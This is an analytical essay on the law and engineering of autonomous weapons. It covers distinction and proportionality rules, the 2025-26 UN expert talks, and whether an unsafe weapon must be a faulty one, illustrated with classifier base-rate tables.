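The principle of distinction, in Article 48, requires armed forces to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only military targets. Article 51 bans indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker doesn't direct it at a specific military target, or uses a weapon that can't be directed at one or whose effects can't be limited as the treaty requires. Firing an accurate missile at random into a town is therefore an indiscriminate attack with a lawful weapon. But a weapon that can't be aimed at a specific military target is unlawful however carefully it is used. The usual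 example is the V-2, a rocket that Germany could aim at London in 1944 but not at a particular factory there.

The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 also requires attackers to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that their targets are not civilian, and must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm.

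These rules apply to attacks, but Article 36 applies earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal, expected use and don't have to foresee every misuse or breakdown. The treaty doesn't prescribe a method or require states to publish the results, so outsiders seldom learn how a review went. A review can go out of date if engineers retrain the software that recognises targets.

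### Lawful deaths and unintended ones

Civilian deaths do not by themselves make an attack unlawful. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, makes this point against critics who treat every civilian death as a failure to distinguish civilians from military targets. Attackers may carry out an attack they know will kill civilians if the target is military, they have kept the harm as low as they can, and the harm is not excessive.

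For example, a commander might destroy a large ammunition depot knowing that the blast will kill a watchman who lives next door. The attack may be lawful if the depot is important enough. The Pentagon may also not count it as an unintended engagement, because its definition includes collateral damage only when the damage is unacceptable. The weapon did what its makers and users wanted, so it had no bug in either the narrow or the broad sense. But anyone who calls a weapon unsafe because it kills civilians would have to count the watchman's death against it.

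A weapon can also hit an unintended target without harming any civilian. A drone that misidentifies a friendly tank as an enemy one and attacks it has failed badly, but the principle of distinction doesn't protect an army from its own weapons.

The principle of distinction protects enemy soldiers who have surrendered, are prisoners, or are too badly wounded to defend themselves. Critics doubt that a machine can recognise them. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that the law requires soldiers to signal surrender clearly, and that machines can recognise signals such as raised hands and discarded weapons. It is harder to judge whether a soldier is too badly wounded to fight, but the law requires less of a helicopter crew than of infantry clearing a trench, because the crew can see less.

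The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, is much less confident. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violations. The ICRC worries about wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. The helicopter comparison describes existing law fairly, but it only partly answers the ICRC, which wants states to adopt a new rule. If soldiers have fewer duties when they can see less, an army could reduce its duties by sending a machine with poor sensors, which may be a good reason to change the law.

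### Does a malfunction break the law?

A machine has no legal duties, so a weapon cannot violate the laws of war. A lawyer has to ask whether a person or a state violated them.

If a missile's guidance fails and it hits a market, the commander has probably not broken the rules described above, provided the commander aimed at a military target, took proper precautions and had no reason to expect the fault. Courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after Lothar Rendulic, a German general whom an American tribunal tried after the Second World War. He had devastated northern Norway because he wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to follow him, and the judges acquitted him of that charge because his mistake was honest.

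The rule gives less protection once a fault is known. If missiles of the same type have already gone astray ten times, commanders can expect some later ones to do so too, and they have to allow for that when they choose a weapon and estimate civilian harm. A malfunction doesn't prove that anyone broke the law, but it isn't always an excuse.

The same reasoning applies to mistakes that a weapon makes while working normally. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* considers anti-tank weapons used in an area where civilians drive construction vehicles, some of which may resemble tanks closely enough to be attacked. According to the article, "the mere possibility of mistargeting civilian objects" doesn't make using the weapons unlawful. Lawfulness depends on how many civilians are likely to be there, how important the enemy armour is, and whether a more discriminating weapon is available.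 The law therefore sets no maximum error rate. A classifier that mistakes one civilian vehicle in 500 for an armoured one might be lawful to use in an empty desert and unlawful beside a bus station.

This argument doesn't fit the proportionality rule well, because the rule concerns *incidental* harm, such as the watchman's death. When a weapon mistakes a digger for a tank, it attacks the digger directly rather than harming it in an attack on something else. A lawyer could instead treat the error as a failure to verify the target. The duty to verify requires attackers to do everything feasible, however valuable the enemy tanks might be.

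Sari (2026) examines what that duty requires when a weapon selects its own targets. He argues that armed forces understand selection as a process of several stages that narrows a pool of candidates, so neither identifying nor selecting a target is ever fully automated. His account helps explain what commanders can check in advance, including the area, the hour and the type of target. It seems less helpful for the final stage, when the weapon chooses an object that no person has seen.

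If the tests didn't resemble the battlefield, the Rendulic rule could even benefit commanders who know little about a weapon's faults, because they can be held responsible for less. The duties to review weapons and verify targets are supposed to prevent this, but they work only if people carry them out thoroughly.

### China's list

In a 2018 position paper for the UN talks, China listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

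- Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
- Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
- Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- Evolution: it learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

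In a 2022 working paper, China used the same features to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and suggested that states could ban systems that have all of them. It also proposed a category of "acceptable" weapons, which can be highly autonomous as long as they remain under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and they comply with the laws of war.

Autonomy, impossibility of termination and evolution all concern loss of operator control. Malfunction isn't on the list, and a weapon could have every listed feature while working exactly as its engineers specified. Evolution comes closest to resistance to operators, but a weapon that learns unexpected things may still obey commands.

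Almost no state would build a weapon with all five features, because an army that couldn't stop its own weapon, or keep it from killing indiscriminately, would be endangering its own soldiers. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues similarly argue in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that no military would deploy a completely unpredictable weapon, because it would be too risky and not effective enough. China could therefore support the ban without giving up any weapon it is likely to want. Because the test requires all five features, a manufacturer could also avoid the ban by adding an off switch, even if nobody ever used it.

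Like China, Britain has set a high bar for calling a system autonomous. A 2017 British doctrine defined autonomous systems as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and the Ministry of Defence went on to declare that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood criticise the doctrine, arguing that a definition should not be designed so that nothing meets it.

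China comes closest to answering this objection with its "acceptable" category, which would require weapons that escape the ban to remain under human control and comply with the law. Armies had been developing blinding laser weapons before states banned them in 1995, so although the weapons were not yet in wide use, the ban stopped something that might well have happened. A defender of China's proposal could cite that ban as a precedent, but it is hard to believe that any army is working towards all five of China's features at once.

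China's proposed ban would be more useful if a weapon needed fewer features to qualify. The ban could then cover any weapon that nobody can stop while it is still choosing targets, even if the weapon never learns.

### Why unpredictable does not mean broken

In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. As Blanchard and colleagues quote it, the ban would cover weapons designed or used so that their effects cannot be "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". The ICRC also recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target and on the time, area and scale of an attack, as well as enough human supervision for someone to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

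Unpredictability depends on what people can foresee, while a malfunction is a failure of the machine. Some malfunctions are predictable. If testers know that five in every hundred bomblets fail to explode, a commander can estimate how many duds a strike will leave in a field, though not where each one will lie. A weapon can also work perfectly and still be unpredictable. An armed drone may attack anything that matches its target profile, as its makers intended, while its users don't know what will cross its path over the next six hours.

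Blanchard and colleagues list malfunction and the ability to adapt as separate hazards. A malfunction can set off a series of unintended engagements, while a weapon that learns in the field may perform better but become harder to predict. A repair crew can deal with a malfunction. But a weapon can also be unpredictable without having a bug in the narrow sense. A drone with six unpredictable hours ahead of it, for example, has nothing to repair, so it needs a shorter mission or a smaller area.

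The word "sufficiently" is a problem in the ICRC's proposal because predictability comes in degrees. Blanchard and colleagues make this point and see no simple way to separate predictable weapons from unpredictable ones. They would weigh unpredictability together with the likelihood and severity of harm and the quality of the evidence for both, and they think a highly unpredictable weapon could be acceptable if its effects were negligible. This approach seems more workable than banning unpredictability itself, but it requires deciding how much risk is tolerable. Blanchard and colleagues would leave that to a forum of many interested parties, though they admit that it is difficult to settle whose tolerance should count when the question affects the whole world.

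In its August 2026 paper, the ICRC also asked states to allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It gave the example of a civilian bus that is a lawful target when chosen, because it is carrying soldiers, but returns to ordinary service before the weapon strikes. The weapon would then hit a protected civilian object, even if it recognised the right bus and worked without a fault. Restricting the weapon to tanks would remove most of this danger, because tanks are rarely put to civilian use.

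### What the UN experts agreed

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. It has separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon, including one on blinding lasers. Its members asked a Group of Governmental Experts, the GGE on LAWS, to agree on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, defined autonomous weapons as systems that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon with this capability met the definition even if it had none of the other features on China's list. Setting its target parameters in advance did not exclude it.

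The word "lethal" was one of the main points of dispute. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, China, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Russia, Ukraine and the United States were among the states that wanted to keep it. Lundgren and Wood quote the experts' final report as covering systems capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". They consider this far too broad, because a system built only to destroy equipment can kill people when debris falls on a town.

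The definition is deliberately broad. On the last day of talks, the Chair explained that it depends on what a system can do, according to a transcript published by the United Nations. The group had considered and rejected proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function, so a manufacturer can't avoid the definition by describing a weapon as anti-tank. Like the Pentagon, the Chair distinguished between a weapon sent against a particular formation that the attackers have identified and one that chooses within a class of targets.

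The December 2025 draft treated control as a condition of lawful use. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to provide it:

- Those responsible for using a weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects, partly by limiting its targets, area, duration and number of attacks.
- The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time.
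- States should make sure that people can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

The "and/or" weakens the last of these. A drone that didn't respond to any order but blew itself up after an hour would comply, even though its operators couldn't stop it during that hour. The clause limits how long a loss of control can last but doesn't require that anyone be able to regain control.

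The draft prohibited the use of weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. This is close to the ICRC's 2021 position, but the draft tied the ban to existing law and to the circumstances of each use. The draft didn't mention malfunction, but it proposed reducing the risk of unintended engagements through understandable controls, clear instructions and better training. A separate clause about understanding what a weapon can and cannot do covered testing.

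A later draft, from July 2026, went further on reliability. According to the ICRC, it required a weapon's targeting functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable" and its operation to be traceable and explainable. Some states objected, and the Chair acknowledged on 3 September, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that they did not regard all of these as agreed terms in the laws of war. He added wording to clarify them. He also deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have.

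The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. The subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) raises the possibility of "Consensus Without Agreement", and the states' own statements lend this some support. Türkiye joined on the understanding that the text created no new obligations and did not require constant direct human control. It also took the clause on mission parameters to allow autonomous functions that a human had authorised in advance, including self-protection. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records Austria's complaint, at a preparatory meeting the following week, that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Austria still wanted to use the agreed elements as the basis for a treaty, as did Human Rights Watch, which called the report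 a sufficient foundation in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

### The November 2026 conference

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new protocol, as Magnus Løvold reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Løvold writes a newsletter for Lex International, which campaigns for such a treaty. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

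The legal news service Jurist reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporting or open to negotiating a binding instrument. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons. It had told the preparatory meeting that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. China's position at that meeting had been less definite. It supported the "continuous development of rules" and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

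The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of the talks. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, delegates were considering a text under which they would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

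The members agreed on that version. The experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief acknowledged a "glass half full or half empty" outcome.

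Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue one elsewhere. They could probably agree on stricter rules without Russia and the United States, as states did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. But Russia, China and the United States never joined the landmine treaty, so it doesn't bind them, and a treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise not bind the countries doing most to develop them.

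## Whether every unsafe weapon is a faulty one

Under the laws of war, a commander can attack unlawfully even if the weapon works perfectly, and may have done nothing unlawful if a missile's guidance fails. Lawyers therefore have to distinguish harm, blame and malfunction. The reduction claim combines them by treating every unsafe weapon as a faulty one. There is a good case for the claim, and most of the arguments against it come from engineers.

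### The case for calling it a defect

The argument is that a weapon that attacks civilians is a faulty product, like a car with bad brakes, because it doesn't do what the army bought it to do. If a drone sent to destroy tanks destroys a bus instead, the strike wastes a munition and may turn the local population against the army. An army also can't use a machine that shoots at its own troops, so it won't buy one that can't tell friend from enemy. Some defenders of autonomous weapons add that a machine able to tell a friendly uniform from an enemy one could also tell an enemy uniform from civilian clothes.

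Investigators can also trace blame much as they would for any other defective product. They can ask whether the manufacturer built what it promised, and whether the buyers wrote sensible requirements and checked what they were given. They can also ask whether a maintenance crew missed a deficiency, whether the officer in charge of the launch took precautions, and whether the commander should have authorised the weapon in that place. Armies already do this when a private shoots a friendly soldier, and the fault often lies with an officer or a sergeant. If every unintended engagement can be traced to somebody who did a job badly, then "unsafe" seems to mean no more than "defective".

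The point about what armies want is only partly right. Telling friend from enemy is often easier than telling enemy from civilian, because an army can fit its own vehicles with transponders that answer a coded signal, but can't fit them to every civilian vehicle. An army also has a stronger incentive to prevent friendly fire, because it suffers those losses itself, whereas mistakes about civilians mostly harm civilians. A defender of the argument could answer that both tasks take common sense, and that no army would buy a machine without it. That may be true of robot infantry, but a drone that hunts vehicles from the air needs much less common sense to be worth buying.

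Only some of the people on the list of those to blame leave the army with a weapon that departs from its specification. They include a manufacturer who misses a requirement, a buyer who fails to notice and a mechanic who lets a part wear out, but not a buyer who writes bad requirements or a commander who sends a sound weapon to the wrong place. People can also die even when everyone on the list does the job well. Defenders of the argument admit this and call such a case a tragedy, but it is hard to describe it as a defect if nobody did anything wrong.

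### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who study dependable computing have a vocabulary that covers most of that list. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, separated three things that people tend to run together when they talk about bugs:

- Failure: the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service, meaning from what the system is supposed to do.
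- Error: the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure.
- Fault: the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. "Bug" is one of several everyday words for a fault.

The drone with swapped labels shows how a fault can lead to an error and then to a failure. The programmer's mistake is a fault, but it stays dormant until the drone detects a bus. The software then stores "troop carrier" in memory, and that false entry is an error. If a second sensor overrules the camera, the error goes no further. Otherwise the drone dives at the bus, which is a failure. The failure of one system can also be a fault for another. If the drone reports that it destroyed a troop carrier, headquarters may base its next order on that false report.

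This scheme's treatment of specifications matters most for the reduction claim. According to Avižienis and colleagues, a service can fail by breaking its specification, or "because this specification did not adequately describe the system function". They call the second case a specification fault. Such a specification may contain an omission, an unwarranted assumption, a contradiction or a typing error. So if a drone follows a rule to finish its attack after losing its radio link, and kills a busload of passengers, an engineer can say that the drone failed and that the fault was in the rule.

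The scheme also counts many other things as faults. Avižienis and colleagues classified faults from eight viewpoints, such as whether people or nature caused them and whether anyone meant harm, and found 31 likely combinations. These include worn parts, cosmic rays, viruses, wrong settings, and operators who break a procedure without realising what damage it could do. Even an enemy's attack usually can't do harm unless the system has an internal fault, called a vulnerability. Nearly every cause of failure on the Pentagon's list fits somewhere in the scheme, and this is the best technical support for the reduction claim.

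But the support depends on judgement, because when a system follows its specification, somebody has to decide whether the result is a failure. The test is whether the service is unacceptable to the system's users, and the passengers on the bus are not users of the drone. Avižienis and colleagues acknowledge that failures "can be subjective and disputable" and that people may recognise a failure only by its consequences.

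They also distinguished reliability, which is continuity of correct service, from safety, which is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A system can have one without the other. They mentioned that safety sometimes conflicts with availability, which is readiness for correct service. For example, a missile that locks itself at the slightest doubt about its target is less likely to kill the wrong people, but also less likely to be ready when its crew needs it.

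### Reliable but dangerous

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks most people still confuse safety with reliability. In a column for Communications of the ACM, she imagines someone firing a gun, pointed away from themselves, first in a large deserted area and then in a crowded shopping mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places and the person fires it the same way, but only the first shot is safe. Inspecting the gun therefore couldn't show which shot was safe.

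Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. It defines safety as the absence of accidents, and an accident as an unplanned and unacceptable loss. The book's best-known illustration is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed even though its landing legs and software both met their specifications. The legs produced a spurious signal as they unfolded, which engineers had expected. The software treated the signal as a touchdown, as required, and shut off the engines too early.

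A system can also be unreliable and safe. A drone that fails to launch half the time is a bad weapon, but it poses little danger to bystanders. Safety and reliability can even conflict. *Engineering a Safer World* notes that the most effective ways to prevent a nuclear bomb from detonating accidentally, other than not building it, also make it less likely to detonate when intended.

The book explains such conflicts by separating a system's mission from the constraints on how it may carry out that mission. A chemical plant's mission is to make chemicals, and one constraint is that it must not poison the neighbours. The plant can make chemicals successfully for years while poisoning them. An anti-tank drone's mission is to destroy tanks, and a constraint is that it must spare everything else. Buyers test whether the drone destroys tanks more thoroughly than whether it spares everything else,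 because they bought it to destroy tanks.

Leveson also says that in forty years and hundreds of software-related accidents, she has seen none in which programmers wrongly implemented requirements that were correct, complete and safe. The requirements were always at fault. Testing is therefore of limited help, because it shows at most that software matches its requirements. Mathematical proof is also limited, because it can only show that two formal models agree.

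The way Leveson counts probably explains part of why the figure is as low as "none". After almost any accident, an investigator can find a requirement that would have prevented it and call the original set incomplete. In the case of the swapped labels, Leveson could ask why nobody required an independent check on them. The figure also comes from one engineer's experience rather than a survey. Even so, a single accident like the Mars lander's is enough to disprove the narrow reduction claim.

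A defender of the broad claim can accept everything in the column and reply that unsafe requirements are bugs too. Leveson and the defender would then agree about every accident and disagree only about what to call a bug. The gun in the mall is harder for the defender to explain, because nobody wrote a bad requirement for it and the only thing wrong is where someone chose to fire it.

### A standard for hazards with nothing broken

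Car makers have had to distinguish between unsafe and faulty systems in their procedures. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a family of standards, ISO 26262, for faults in a car's electronics and software. But a pedestrian-detection camera can miss someone in low sun even when every part of it is working, so ISO wrote a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards from what it calls functional insufficiencies.

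ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) defines functional insufficiencies to include gaps in the specification of what the vehicle should do, and inadequate specifications or performance in the electronic parts that do it. The introduction lists hazards from these insufficiencies alongside "hazards due to failures" and requires makers to deal with both. An earlier ISO version left faults entirely to ISO 26262 and also covered "reasonably foreseeable misuse by persons". Zhao's *此安全非彼安全* (2026), a paper on how Chinese engineers translate "safety" and "security", gives as a typical case a car whose perception system has no random hardware fault but creates a safety risk because its performance is limited.

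If car safety standards applied to drones, only the swapped labels in the bus example would clearly fall under ISO 26262. The classifier that mistook a muddy bus for a troop carrier had insufficient performance. The rule about finishing the attack after losing the link was an insufficient specification. Users who told the drone to attack any large vehicle after dark were misusing it in a way its makers could have foreseen.

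Avižienis and colleagues would call a gap in the specification a fault, but the car industry had a practical reason to separate insufficiencies from faults. Engineers find ordinary faults by comparing the car with its specification, but that check will pass the camera that fails in low sun. To find an insufficiency like this one, they have to search for situations that nobody thought of when writing the specification.

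The standard doesn't fit weapons well. A confused car can usually slow down and stop, which is fairly safe, and its maker never wants it to hit anybody. But if a weapon breaks off its attack whenever it is confused, the enemy can easily stop it by confusing it. The standard's wording may also change, because ISO marked the 2022 edition for revision in October 2025.

### Can software malfunction at all?

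In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) made a similar distinction long before anyone wrote standards for automated cars. He argued that the objection that machines cannot make mistakes confuses two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An error of conclusion is possible only when people attach a meaning to the machine's output. A machine that prints "0 = 1" has made an error of conclusion, even if all its components work properly.

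Turing added that a machine which draws conclusions by induction, generalising from past cases, is bound to get some of them wrong. A trained classifier is such a machine. It generalises from thousands of labelled photographs and wrongly concludes that the muddy shape between the trees is a troop carrier, even though its circuits work. The case of the swapped labels is harder to categorise. The conclusion is false here too, but the computer correctly carries out the program it has, so the hardware has made no error of functioning in Turing's sense.

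In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) argued that, strictly speaking, software hardly malfunctions. They divided malfunctions into two types. An artefact dysfunctions when it doesn't do what it is supposed to do, like a screwdriver with a worn tip. It misfunctions when it does its job but has unintended bad side effects, like an oven that cooks well but damages the kitchen floor.

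Individual copies of a program, they argued, can neither perform worse than other copies nor have side effects that other copies lack. Suppose a programmer means to multiply two numbers but writes an instruction that adds them. Every copy of the program will add them correctly. No copy performs worse than the others unless the hardware is at fault, so the mistake is the designer's. The same reasoning applies to side effects. In 2008 an update to the online game EVE Online stopped several thousand computers from starting up, because one of its files had the same name as the operating system's file of start-up instructions. Every copy of the update had this flaw, so there was no normal copy to compare them with. A program as a whole can misfunction, but only by comparison with another program that does the same job without the side effect.

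On this account, the software in the drone with swapped labels didn't malfunction, because it did exactly what its programmer had written. This fits the part of the reduction claim about tracing blame, since investigators would go straight to the software's designers. But it is a problem for anyone who defines an unsafe weapon as a malfunctioning one, because the most familiar kind of software bug would no longer count as a malfunction.

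Floridi and colleagues' test for side effects has odd results for weapons. They count a bad effect as a misfunction only if it is avoidable, meaning that a comparable product could do the same job without the effect and without extraordinary effort. Exhaust fumes from a petrol car are a regrettable feature while there is no practical alternative, but may become a misfunction as clean cars spread. By the same reasoning, a drone that hits one bus for every ten tanks might not be misfunctioning this year, but would be next year if a rival sold one that hit no buses, even though the drone and the danger to bus passengers would be unchanged. Floridi and colleagues do allow comparison with a possible program that nobody has written, but if that means a flawless one, almost every weapon misfunctions.

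De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reject the argument. They think it falsely assumes that software engineers completely control what a machine does and that software is a self-contained unit. Programs have become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and creating and running them involves many people and other programs. A digital product can therefore perform badly even when the hardware is sound and nobody made a design error. In a short summary of the paper, de Haas adds that there is often no single clear answer to what failed, why, or who could have anticipated it.

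The reply seems right about modern weapons. A drone may carry a classifier that one company trained on pictures labelled by another, running on a third company's chip with map data that changed last week. Yet Floridi and colleagues are right that copies of the classifier will all make much the same mistake, such as confusing the same muddy bus with a troop carrier. Their description of this mistake as a design error fits badly, because the designers chose a training method and accepted an error rate but did not design the particular mistakes, which came out of the training. If it is often unclear who could have anticipated a failure, the list of people to blame is also less useful than it seemed.

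### A weapon that passes its tests and hits the wrong vehicles

Suppose that an army buys drones whose specification requires the classifier to detect at least 98% of enemy armoured vehicles and wrongly flag no more than 1% of other vehicles. Testers confirm that it meets both requirements. The drones then patrol an area where 1,000 vehicles pass, 10 of them targets, and attack everything that the classifier flags.

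Weapons that attack 98% of targets and 1% of other vehicles would, on average, hit 9.8 targets and 9.9 other vehicles in a group of 10 targets and 990 others. Slightly more than half of the strikes would therefore hit unintended vehicles, even though the code contains no mistake, no part has broken, and the classifier performs exactly as specified.

This happens because the 1% applies to a much larger group than the 98% does. If *p* is the proportion of vehicles that are targets, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of strikes that are unintended is

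*f*(1 − *p*) / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The army can change that share drastically without touching the drone, just by sending it somewhere else:

| Targets per 1,000 vehicles | Targets attacked | Others attacked | Share of strikes unintended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 490 | 5 | 1% |
| 100 | 98 | 9 | 8% |
| 10 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.98 | 9.99 | 91% |

The top row might describe an armoured assault on a front that civilians have left, and the bottom row an ordinary road behind the lines. As with the gun in the desert and the mall, the difference is where the weapon is used. A commander who knows only that the drone is "98% accurate" can't tell which row applies.

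The figures also support part of the argument from armies' interests. No army would be happy with the bottom row, where it uses eleven munitions to destroy one tank. But at 8% an army might be quite content, particularly if the drones are cheap, even though they also hit nine other vehicles.

Real figures would be less certain than these. Leveson warns against trusting such probabilities at all, since almost every accident in those forty years involved a system whose risk assessment had ruled it out. The rates of 98% and 1% describe the vehicles that the testers used, and may be too optimistic for others. If they are, the army hits more of the wrong vehicles, so the uncertainty doesn't support the claim that a weapon which meets its specification is safe.

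### The claim under each sense of "bug"

The drone has no bug in the narrow sense, because the built system matches its specification. It is still unsafe under the definition based on unintended targets, so it refutes the claim that every unsafe weapon is faulty, if "faulty" means having a bug in this narrow sense.

A defender of the narrow claim who blames the army for a poor specification concedes that the specification allowed an unsafe weapon. It would have been wise for the army to limit the share of strikes that are unintended, say to 5%, and the drone would then have broken its specification. But the drone would break that limit on one road and meet it on another, so an engineer could no longer find the bug by comparing the drone with its specification unless the army specified the traffic as well.

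In the broad sense of "bug", which covers any departure from what the makers or users intended, the 9.9 strikes on other vehicles are bugs almost by definition, so calling them bugs adds very little. It also doesn't help an engineer find the cause, because a mistyped coordinate, a decoy, a misaligned planner and a cracked circuit board are all bugs in this sense.

The broad claim also leaves out several things people mean when they call a weapon unsafe. The most obvious is harm that the users intended, such as a strike that a commander orders on a hospital, which involves no bug. A defender of the claim can reasonably answer that this is a crime, not a safety problem, just as a murderer holding an accurate rifle doesn't make the rifle unsafe. Most engineers would agree, since the Pentagon's system safety standard also covers only unintentional harm, but someone living near the hospital might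 not.

That answer doesn't work as well for harm that users accept. Suppose the commander has read the table, knows that about half the strikes will hit other vehicles, and launches the drones anyway because the ten targets matter so much. The commander doesn't want any of those other vehicles hit, but the operation as a whole goes as planned, and the makers delivered the drone they had promised. One could say that there were about ten bugs, one for each wrong vehicle, or that there were none. It would be strange if the drone's safety depended on which description an engineer preferred.

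A weapon may also be unsafe without being faulty when its users deliberately give up control of it. An army might choose a drone that nobody can recall after launch, because a drone without a radio receiver is harder to jam. If the drone then destroys only enemy tanks, it has done what everyone wanted throughout. Someone who defines safety by operator control would still call it unsafe, and so might a cautious engineer, just as driving blindfolded is unsafe even if the driver gets home. Someone who thinks every unsafe weapon is faulty could borrow an idea from Avižienis and colleagues and call the missing receiver a dormant fault, one that has no effect until somebody needs to stop the drone. That is possible, but the army left the receiver out on purpose, and every weapon that nobody can recall, including an artillery shell, would then have the same fault.

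The claim that every unsafe weapon is faulty is therefore false in the narrow sense of "faulty". In the broad sense, it is true of unintended engagements, mostly by definition, but doubtful for accepted harm and for control that users knowingly gave up.

### Whether the label changes the remedy

An engineer might reply that none of this matters as long as somebody fixes the weapon. But people who hear "bug" tend to expect a patch, and for the drone on the road there is nothing to patch. Its makers can redesign it, or its users can restrict where it flies, or the army can decide not to field it. With 10 targets among 1,000 vehicles, some obvious changes help much more than others:

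| Change | Targets attacked | Others attacked | Share of strikes unintended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 9.9 | 50% |
| Detect every target | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |
| Stricter classifier: 80% detection, 0.2% false alarms | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| Second look, with unrelated mistakes | 9.6 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Second look, with half of the false alarms repeated | 9.6 | 5 | 34% |

Perfect detection does almost nothing to protect bystanders. The stricter classifier protects them better but misses two of the ten targets, so the army has to choose how much of the mission to give up. The second look requires the classifier to flag a vehicle twice before the drone attacks. This works well if the classifier's mistakes on the two looks are unrelated, but they probably won't be, because a bus that resembles a troop carrier through the trees will still resemble one a moment later. A different sensor would help more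 than a second look from the same camera.

As with the buses, restricting use may be the best remedy. If the drones fly only where half the vehicles are targets, the unintended share falls to 1% with the original classifier. A commander can order this the same afternoon, whereas retraining a classifier may take months, and a team that sees the problem as a software bug may never suggest the restriction. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* (2026), an MIT paper, likewise argues for eliminating hazards, or making them much rarer, by means other than redundancy (adding duplicates or backups). Leveson similarly treats writing requirements as a problem for system engineering rather than software engineering.

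One argument for the label "bug" is that it implies somebody should fix the problem. If a manufacturer can excuse every wrong strike as an "insufficiency" or an inherent limitation of the technology, it has less reason to improve the classifier, and the buyer has less reason to complain. An army could avoid this by recording each unintended strike as a failure that needs explaining, while leaving open whether the cause was the code, the requirements or the orders.

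There may also be no remedy that is good enough. If the army needs a drone to work on ordinary roads, and after a redesign it still hits one wrong vehicle for every two targets, it may be one the army should not field. People who call the problem a bug are likely to put off that decision, because a bug sounds like something the next version will fix.

### Who decides how many mistakes are acceptable

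Whether a redesigned drone is good enough depends on how many wrong strikes people will tolerate. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that the wrong people have been setting safety standards for military AI, and have set them too low. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

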